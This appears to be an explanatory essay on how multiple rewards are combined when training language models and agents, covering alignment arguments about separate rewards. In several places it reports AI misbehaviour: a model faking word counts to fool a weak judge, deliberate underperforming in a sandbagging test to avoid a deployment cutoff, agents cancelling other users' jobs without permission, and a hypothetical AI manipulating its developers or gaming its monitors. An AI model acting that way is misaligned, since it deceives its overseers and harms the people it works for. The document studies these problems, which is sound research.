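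Normalising first doesn't always preserve a difference, either. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three answers in which the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel. Every advantage is then 0, just as when the code adds first, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that their method handles better.

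The case for GDPO therefore rests on its experiments. In one, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with GDPO was 32.8 per cent accurate and used the right format 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation keeps slightly more distinctions than the ordinary one, but the model trained with it never learned the format.

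Another experiment rewarded correct answers to maths problems and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of hard competition problems:

| Training | Correct (%) | Too long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Add first | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Normalise first | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Add first, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
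| Normalise first, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The models learned brevity first because it is easier than correctness, and this lowered their accuracy somewhat. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and it raised accuracy at least as much as changing the order of adding and normalising did. Without this condition, the two orders differed by less than a point on the four other sets of maths problems, and GRPO was ahead on two.

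In these experiments, the merged number is used only for training. The finished model doesn't calculate it when choosing its next word, and Liu and colleagues report accuracy and length separately when they evaluate the model.

### Putting one reward first

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers gives correctness priority, but the model then learns nothing from the difference between a short wrong answer and a long one. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, keep this information but limit its influence. They normalise a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, separately. If the two advantages have the same sign, their method adds them. If the signs conflict, the result is approximately

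primary × (1 − tanh(α × |auxiliary| / |primary|))

Here α is the weight on the auxiliary reward, and the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The auxiliary reward can therefore shrink the primary advantage but not reverse it. For example, a short wrong answer might have a primary advantage of −0.5 and an auxiliary advantage of 1.5. Adding them gives 1, which would encourage the wrong answer. With α = 1, the formula gives about −0.002. A final normalisation can shift these values, but the wrong answer still ranks below every correct one.

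Yuan and colleagues report that their method consistently did best on the primary reward and was best or competitive on the auxiliary one. Its guarantee covers only pairs of answers on opposite sides of the primary average. If two answers have primary advantages of 0.1 and 1.5 and auxiliary advantages of 2 and 0, the first gets a total of 2.1 and the second 1.5, so the answer that is worse on the primary reward ranks higher. This reversal can't happen when every answer is either right or wrong, because all the correct answers in a group then have the same primary advantage.

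*EvoIdeator* (2026) is also meant to put some rewards first, but its formula often does the opposite. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write research proposals. A judge checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no items and suggests corrections, and the model then revises its draft. Five items are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risk, and method. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic, meaning that a proposal must satisfy the primary items before the secondary ones count.

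According to the printed formula, a proposal that passes at least four primary items earns one point for each primary item it passes. Any other proposal earns one point for each item it passes out of all nine.

| Primary items passed | Secondary items passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The reward ranges from 0 to 7, but only a proposal that fails two primary items can earn 7. A flawless proposal earns 5. The formula is unlikely to be a misprint, because the text beside it gives the same rule and says it is meant to stop secondary items from diluting the signal once a proposal has nearly all the primary ones. But the rule also takes away points already earned. A proposal with three primary and three secondary items earns 6. If the model fixes a fourth primary item, the reward drops to 4, and fixing the fifth raises it only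 to 5.

The trained model nevertheless improved. After one revision, it passed each of the five primary items more often than the untrained model did, including 35 per cent against 19 for risk and 58 against 39 for method. The plain count probably explains this, because it rewards each of the first three primary items. On the test questions, the trained model's first drafts passed only about 1.5 primary items on average, and its revised ones about 3.2. The revised drafts are thus close to the point where the formula starts to penalise progress. (These figures come from a different judge than the one used in training, so the training scores may have been higher.)

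EvoIdeator reports that its trained model scored 18 per cent on length, against 33 per cent for the untrained model, and attributes the drop to the priority given to scientific quality. The formula doesn't support this explanation well, because length counts as much as any primary item until a proposal has passed four primary items.

A reward of five points per primary item and one per secondary item would rank individual proposals as intended. A proposal with five primary items and no secondary ones would score 25, while one with three primary and four secondary would score 19. A single number is enough here because items are scored in whole points and the secondary ones can never add up to five. Over many proposals, though, the model could still trade a slightly lower average on the primary items for a higher average on the secondary ones. Weighted sums had the same limit in the example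 of the kitchen and the hallway.

### Adding up a rubric

The usual way to merge rubric items is also a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds the results.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can fail in medical advice. Each criterion earns a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet. A model can therefore miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink enough water. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such a sum and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on the detailed kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral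 clearly. A language model judged both.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. This may be because the reward favoured mentioning relevant items over giving the key advice. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing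 alone changed the reward by about 1 point.

The criteria in the third row of the table are the same, word for word, but an answer earns points for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. This change recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the merging rule caused part of the loss. Changing the weights recovered nothing, and training the model to write answers 42 per cent shorter recovered very little. The last row adds failure clauses, which cancel a group's points if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care.

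Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that these rewards still add the groups' points together, so the model can make up for failing one group by scoring well on another. In a separate test on writing tasks, however, a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

Coverage is both the training signal and, in much published work, the evaluation standard. Anyone who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training improved the medical model. The loss showed up only under a second standard, which the model had not trained on.

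Weights also don't fully control how much each criterion counts. Judges often give a graded score based on how much more likely they are to answer "yes" than "no". Suppose the average score rises from −10 to 10 when an answer meets one criterion, and from −1 to 1 when it meets another. With equal weights, the first criterion counts ten times as much, just as a module with inflated rewards would count more than the others.

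Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, used the true answers to rescale every criterion so that meeting it was worth the same on average. This made the results worse. With one judge, the share of groups of answers in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because scaling up the scores on a criterion where the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad also magnifies the judge's random errors. Fan and colleagues got the best rankings of the methods they compared by instead limiting how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two answers.

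The test counts a ranking as correct if answers that meet more criteria rank higher. This is a reasonable way to check a sum, but it assumes that the number of criteria met is what matters. In the fever case, an answer could meet many criteria and still be worse than one that met only a few but included advice to take the baby to hospital.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam design. It estimates an answer's quality from the pattern of criteria the answer passes and fails, much as exam designers estimate a student's ability from their right and wrong answers. Training on this estimate gave scores that averaged 1.7 points above GRPO's over four sets of tasks. The method still reduces the criteria to one number for training. It also assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, which is hard to defend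 for a rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity.

### Training for a distribution of rewards

Merging rewards early also hides disagreement about what a good answer is. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) replace the single reward function with a distribution over reward functions in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ROSA, has the model write several answers, takes the highest score that each reward function gives to any of them, and then averages those scores across the reward functions.

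One test used two opposite rewards. The first gave 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones in some prompts, and the reverse in others. The second was always the negative of the first, so the average of the two was always 0 and the model learned nothing from ordinary training.

With ROSA, a set of two odd answers scores 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, which averages to 0. A set with one odd and one even answer scores 1 because it contains a best answer for each reward. The model learned to produce odd and even answers about equally often.

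ROSA credits each answer with the set's score minus the score the set would have without that answer. This is a difference reward, with answers in place of robots. In the mixed set, each answer gets a credit of 1, because without it one of the rewards would fall from 1 to −1. In the set with two odd answers, neither gets any credit, because the set would score the same with only the other one. An answer's credit therefore depends on the other answers in the set.

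The designer can control the mixture of answers through the probabilities of the reward functions. Suppose one reward function accepts only answer A and has a probability of 80 per cent, while another accepts only answer B and has a probability of 20 per cent. With sets of two answers, the best policy gives A 80 per cent of the time. With sets of four, it gives A only about 61 per cent of the time, because a larger set is likely to contain A even when the policy gives it less often.

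In a maths test, GX-Chen and colleagues used four reward functions, each of which accepted correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA's answers covered all four ranges and were just as accurate overall. In another test, eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution, with no indication of which ones. ROSA outperformed ordinary training and two cautious methods, one that used the lowest of the eight scores and one that penalised disagreement among the judges.

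ROSA still trains on one weighted number per answer, but each reward function compares the answers before the results are merged, so opposite preferences don't cancel. The whole set of answers also gets a scalar score, which is why the method can favour a random policy even though no reward for individual answers could.

### Rewards for teams of agents

The same choice between separate and merged rewards arises when several language-model agents work for different people. If each agent is rewarded only for its own user's results, the agents may compete for a resource that one of them could use better, like the two cleaning robots in one flat. Rewarding every agent for the team's total removes that incentive, but in a large team it gives each agent little information about its own contribution.

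*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied how existing models behave in such situations, without training them on either kind of reward. It compared one agent that served every user with teams of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. In the first task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget. In the second, four programmers wanted to merge their fixes before a deadline, but there was only time for some of the fixes. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, and the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. The scores are percentages of the best possible result for the first two tasks and success rates for the clinic.

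| Task | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging fixes | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Merging fixes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 70 |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 45 |

No agent received these totals as a reward, so they are evaluation standards. The teams often lacked a decision scale. The order in which they merged fixes matched the fixes' value for only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs, compared with at least 97 per cent for the single agent. The researchers then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader who dropped the last fix. The teams' scores rose to 97 per cent, above the single agent's. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order of priority but no leader.

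But separate goals don't explain the whole gap, because the single agent could also see every request. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent across all scenarios, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. This improvement required neither a common ranking nor a team reward.

Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher team totals than runs of the same scenario without it. Training every agent on the team's total could therefore encourage agents to cancel other people's work, and training each agent only on its own user's results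 would give it no reason to stop.

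## Are agents with many rewards easier to align?

In the shared computing task, runs in which agents cancelled other users' jobs usually had higher team totals. A single number can rise when an agent does something its users would object to. Some researchers think that separate rewards would make it easier to align AI systems, that is, to get them to do what people intend.

Vamplew and colleagues make this case against the pebble collector, which *Reward is Enough* offered as a promising route to general intelligence. They compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. They also give a more ordinary example, in which agents that trade homeowners' green electricity might learn to submit bluff bids because a reward for comfort and low bills doesn't include the harm to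 the market.

The comparison with paperclips objects both to the agent having only one reward and to that reward having no upper limit. Adding another reward doesn't fix the lack of a limit. Suppose the pebble collector also loses 50 points for each hectare of beach it ruins. If it adds up its rewards, it will still ruin any hectare with more than 50 pebbles on it. A single reward, however, can have a limit. If pebbles after the thousandth earn nothing, the agent has much less reason to start a company.

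Separate scores make it easier to set a firm limit on one kind of harm. *MOAE* (2026), a method that searches for better versions of a language-model agent, scores each version separately on its task, tool use and safety. It discards any version that does worse than the original on the task or on safety, so a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also treats helpfulness and safety as separate criteria.

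A designer could write a scalar reward with a heavy penalty for crossing a limit, but getting it right may take longer than with multiple rewards. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss their earlier work on agents that avoid side effects. On some problems, they found it much harder and slower to find settings that led to a safe policy for single-objective agents than for multi-objective ones.

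### Changing the trade-off after deployment

People rarely specify a reward correctly at the first attempt, and their priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent uses a multi-policy method, so it has policies ready for other weightings. After it has followed the policy that fits the current weighting, a reviewer looks at the results and decides what to change. For the cleaning robot, the possible repairs might look like this:

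| Complaint | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The flat is spotless but the battery is always flat by evening | Wrong trade-off | Select another policy |
| Cleaning the rug uses far more charge than the robot expected | Wrong estimate | Train further on the same rewards |
| The robot wakes the baby | Missing objective | Add a reward and change the system |

Only the first repair avoids retraining, and it can't help with an objective that nobody included.

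Separate objectives could also help an agent notice when to ask for help. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises the parrot as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. It could call a person, or shut down safely if nobody answers. If the parrot flies straight at the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for later review.

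The cycle depends on a reviewer who can tell what went wrong. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They think oversight is still worth attempting and that separate objectives would make such a system more transparent. But they also allow the AI system to review itself, which would be a poor safeguard against deception.

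### Separate rewards for plans and words

Byrnes's proposal in *Reward Is Not Enough* addresses deception. He imagines an AI system trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network comes up with designs, and another chooses the words that describe them to its developers. If a single reward trains both parts and makes the system too eager to finish the panel, it may choose words that manipulate the developers into letting it continue.

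Byrnes would give the word-choosing part its own reward for clear and honest communication, with no credit for a better panel. He accepts one reward would be enough if developers could shape the system's motives precisely, because the system would then want to help them and choose its words accordingly. He doesn't expect them to manage this, especially early in training, when the system is still learning that people exist. He admits he has no specific plan for building the two parts.

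OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a related method as an early proof of concept. After answering a user, the model writes a separate confession that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. The confession earns a reward only for honesty. A model that cheats on the task and admits it gets this reward and keeps the one for the task.

Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt would pass the tests 10 per cent of the time and a cheat would pass 50 per cent of the time, so cheating earns more on the task. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that cheated can point to exactly how it did so, which is easy to check. If the judge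 accepts such an admission 90 per cent of the time, confessing earns more than lying.

They tested this by training a model with a deliberately weak judge for both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but its accuracy on the confessions rose to nearly 100 per cent. In one case, the model gave false word counts and then admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

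Training also made confessions more candid on most of the other tests, but not on one for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In that test, the model had reason to believe that a score above 50 per cent would stop its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. That motive may be the most important thing for a developer to learn from a confession. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might give honest answers only to the questions its developers thought to ask.

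Byrnes wanted different rewards for different parts of a network, but in this experiment the same network writes both the answer and the confession. Barak and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model can use its internal reasoning about the answer when it confesses. The experiment therefore supports a separate reward for honesty, but it doesn't show that a separate part of the network needs to receive that reward.

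### Can people understand the agent better?

The cleaning robot chose the hallway over the dock because the hallway's Q-value was 2 higher for cleaning and only 1 lower for charging. The summed Q-values of 8 and 7 don't show this tradeoff. Researchers call explanations that use the separate Q-values reward decomposition, and they often display the values as bars.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At 14 points in the game, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, and at the end they described how it made decisions. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

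People who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, gave better descriptions than people who didn't (p = 0.012). Part of this gain may come from the instructions. The experimenters introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and one of the four main points they looked for in a description was that the agent maximised its score.

A subtler finding is harder to explain that way. Only eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for damaging its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. This fault arose because the agent had learned its values with Sarsa while still making some random moves, so they included penalties for allies it might later hit by accident. The random moves stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same.

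The bars were less useful for predicting what the agent would do. At three of the 14 points, the group with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and some of its members complained that there was too much to take in.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people which of two rewards an agent put first, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged agents on a simulated motorway and 159 judged agents in Ms. Pac-Man. Some saw videos of the agent, and others saw still images with reward bars. The scenes were either ones where the agent's decision mattered a lot or a random sample.

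People with the bars did significantly better in both studies. One of the harder cases was a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

| Scenes | Correct with videos (%) | Correct with bars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 44 |
| Important | 26 | 55 |

Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time. Septon and colleagues concede that the question suited the bars unusually well, because it was about exactly what the bars display. The bars made little difference to how confident or satisfied people felt, so users may not be able to tell which explanations are helping them.

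The Ms. Pac-Man agents also illustrate why reading the reward function isn't enough. An ordinary pill was worth 1 point and a ghost between 20 and 160, but the agent that learned from these rewards without extra weights concentrated on the pills because there were so many of them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 55 per cent of participants who saw only the reward functions did no better than chance at choosing ones that would improve the agent's policy. However, the reported percentages are consistent with a study of only 11 people.

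Estimating each part of the reward separately can help engineers explain why learning has gone wrong. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) adapted a standard method, soft actor-critic, to make such estimates. Their first version performed worse than the original method on eight simulated control tasks. After two changes to the training procedure, it performed slightly better overall.

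The Sony AI team also introduced a measure of influence, which estimates how much the agent's action would change if one reward were removed. A large reward can have no influence. If the cleaning robot got 100 points a day whatever it did, those points would make up most of its expected return but would not change its behaviour.

In one demonstration, a simulated two-legged robot learned to stand still instead of walking. The influence measure showed that the penalty for falling dominated its early decisions. When MacGlashan and colleagues cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made more progress early in training. In another demonstration, a spacecraft's predictions of its landing reward stayed flat after touchdown because the simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's observations didn't change in that time. Adding a timer to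 the observations improved the predictions.

These demonstrations come from the tool's designers and don't test whether other engineers find faults faster with it. The separate values are also limited as a guide for the review-and-adjust cycle, because they describe what the agent expects under its present policy, not what would happen if someone changed the weights and the agent learned a new policy.

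More recent work has continued to split rewards for inspection. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) asks a language model to write a racing agent's rewards as separate components, so that they are easier to evaluate and improve later. But splitting doesn't always produce informative parts. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) divided a model of people's preferences into a shared part and a part for each user. The method recovered individual differences that they had planted in artificial data, but on two real data sets, the user-specific parts didn't reliably improve prediction.

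All the game and driving agents in the two user studies chose actions by adding up their Q-values. An agent can therefore give this kind of explanation and still have a single decision scale, as long as it records the separate values before adding them.

### More rewards, more things to go wrong

Each additional reward is another chance to make a mistake. If every reward has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious error, a system with ten of them has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Vamplew and colleagues suggest using several independently written rewards to protect against such errors. Whether this works depends on how the agent combines them. Suppose three rewards are meant to measure safety, and one wrongly gives a dangerous action 100 points while the others each give it −10. An agent that adds the scores gets 80 and takes the action. An agent that uses the lowest score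 rejects it, but one reward that wrongly gives −10 to every useful action can then stop the agent from taking any of them.

The rule for combining rewards can also be wrong even when each reward is correct. In EvoIdeator, for example, a proposal lost points for passing a fourth primary item. Separate rewards make the rule easier to inspect, but someone still has to notice the error.

Parts with different rewards may also work against each other. In the solar panel example, the planning part might learn to give the word-choosing part misleading information. The reports would then be false even though they matched the information the word-choosing part had. Byrnes accepts in *Reward Is Not Enough* that parts might trick or hack one another, and says designers would be "nuts to ignore" this.

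Byrnes denies, however, that such a system must be unstable. An agent is reflectively stable if, after thinking about its own design, it wouldn't want to change it. Byrnes says he would happily use AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, without wanting to change its goals to match his own. Nor would he rewire his visual system to pursue the same reward as the rest of his brain, because it might then keep him from seeing a spider, and he would rather see it.

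Byrnes qualifies the example by saying he would want AlphaZero to share his goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeking agent. His argument therefore shows that an agent doesn't have to be unified to be stable, but it offers little reassurance about a system with several powerful planners.

Byrnes also points out that the boundary of an agent is arbitrary. An AI system with one reward and a separate program that monitors its thoughts could count as a single system with conflicting parts. Giving the AI system a unified reward doesn't remove this conflict. But designers may have more control over an outside monitor because they can stop information from flowing back to the AI system, whereas a planner and the part that speaks for it have to exchange information to work.

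The greatest danger comes in the middle of training. At first, the planning part isn't capable enough to undermine the others. By the end, if all goes well, the system understands how its parts work and endorses the arrangement. Byrnes calls the gap between these stages the "Fraught Valley". Developers can make it start later by making the monitoring and motivation systems harder to corrupt, and end sooner by instilling good motives earlier, perhaps by teaching the system about its role before it learns much about itself. Byrnes describes the whole task as "a terrifying awful mess" and doesn't think any defence would hold against a superintelligent opponent.

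Evolution could adjust the balance between singing and foraging over millions of birds, in a fairly stable environment, until it worked. Developers lack this advantage if their systems are rapidly becoming more capable, because a balance between parts that works at one level of ability may fail at the next.

### Rewards and learned goals

Many arguments on both sides assume that an agent ends up pursuing whatever reward it was given. Some alignment researchers reject this assumption, arguing that reward changes an agent but need not become its goal.

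Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as those that recognise rubbish and move the arm, and none of these has to represent the reward. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward directly, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. A robot that cares about collecting rubbish then has a reason not to press the button.

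This argument is consistent with the theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, because those theorems usually assume that the agent tries every action often enough. A real robot that tried everything would soon damage itself, for example by falling down stairs. The argument is strongest for methods that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE and PPO, and weaker for an agent that explicitly searches for the plan with the most reward.

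If the argument is right, the number of rewards doesn't determine the number of goals. A robot that learns from the sum of its rewards for dirt and charge might learn one tendency to seek out dirt and another to stay near its dock, with no overall aim uniting them. Two rewards can also produce a single tendency. If the dock and most of the dirt are in the kitchen, the cleaning and charging modules may both learn to head there, and may still do so after the owner moves the dock to the hallway.

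Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* distinguishes two kinds of failure that this example conflates. A reward can give points for the wrong thing, as when a program earns full marks by replacing its tests with code that always passes. Or the reward can be right, but the learned values the agent uses to judge its plans can make it misjudge them in new situations. Separate rewards may make the first kind of failure easier to find, but they don't prevent the second, because each part's values can still generalise badly.

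Agents might still come to seek reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this is plausible because seeking reward is a simple goal that works across all of an agent's training tasks. A language model has also read about reinforcement learning before being trained with it, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Redwood Research adds that an agent might instead seek influence or its own deployment, which could be harder to detect. If developers train away only the obvious reward-seekers, they may be left with agents that seek influence or deployment.

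A model that receives each reward separately, with no total to maximise, can still behave as if only one of them mattered. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both much weaker than today's leading models, in ten runs of 100 steps per task. In one task, the model had to keep a level near a target. It earned 1 point for each unit it added, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit between the level and the target. At 20 units above the target, adding 5 more would earn 5 points and raise the penalty from 200 to 250.

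The models had no trouble waiting for a level to fall when they managed only one, but they often failed to wait when they managed two independent levels, although the right action for each was the same. In many runs across the tasks, the models acted sensibly for tens of steps and then began to maximise one objective while neglecting another, even as the penalties came to outweigh the gains.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose showed the models these rewards as text but didn't train the models on them, so the experiment doesn't show what goals training with several rewards would produce. They also never showed the models a single total, so we don't know whether a total would have kept the models from going wrong.
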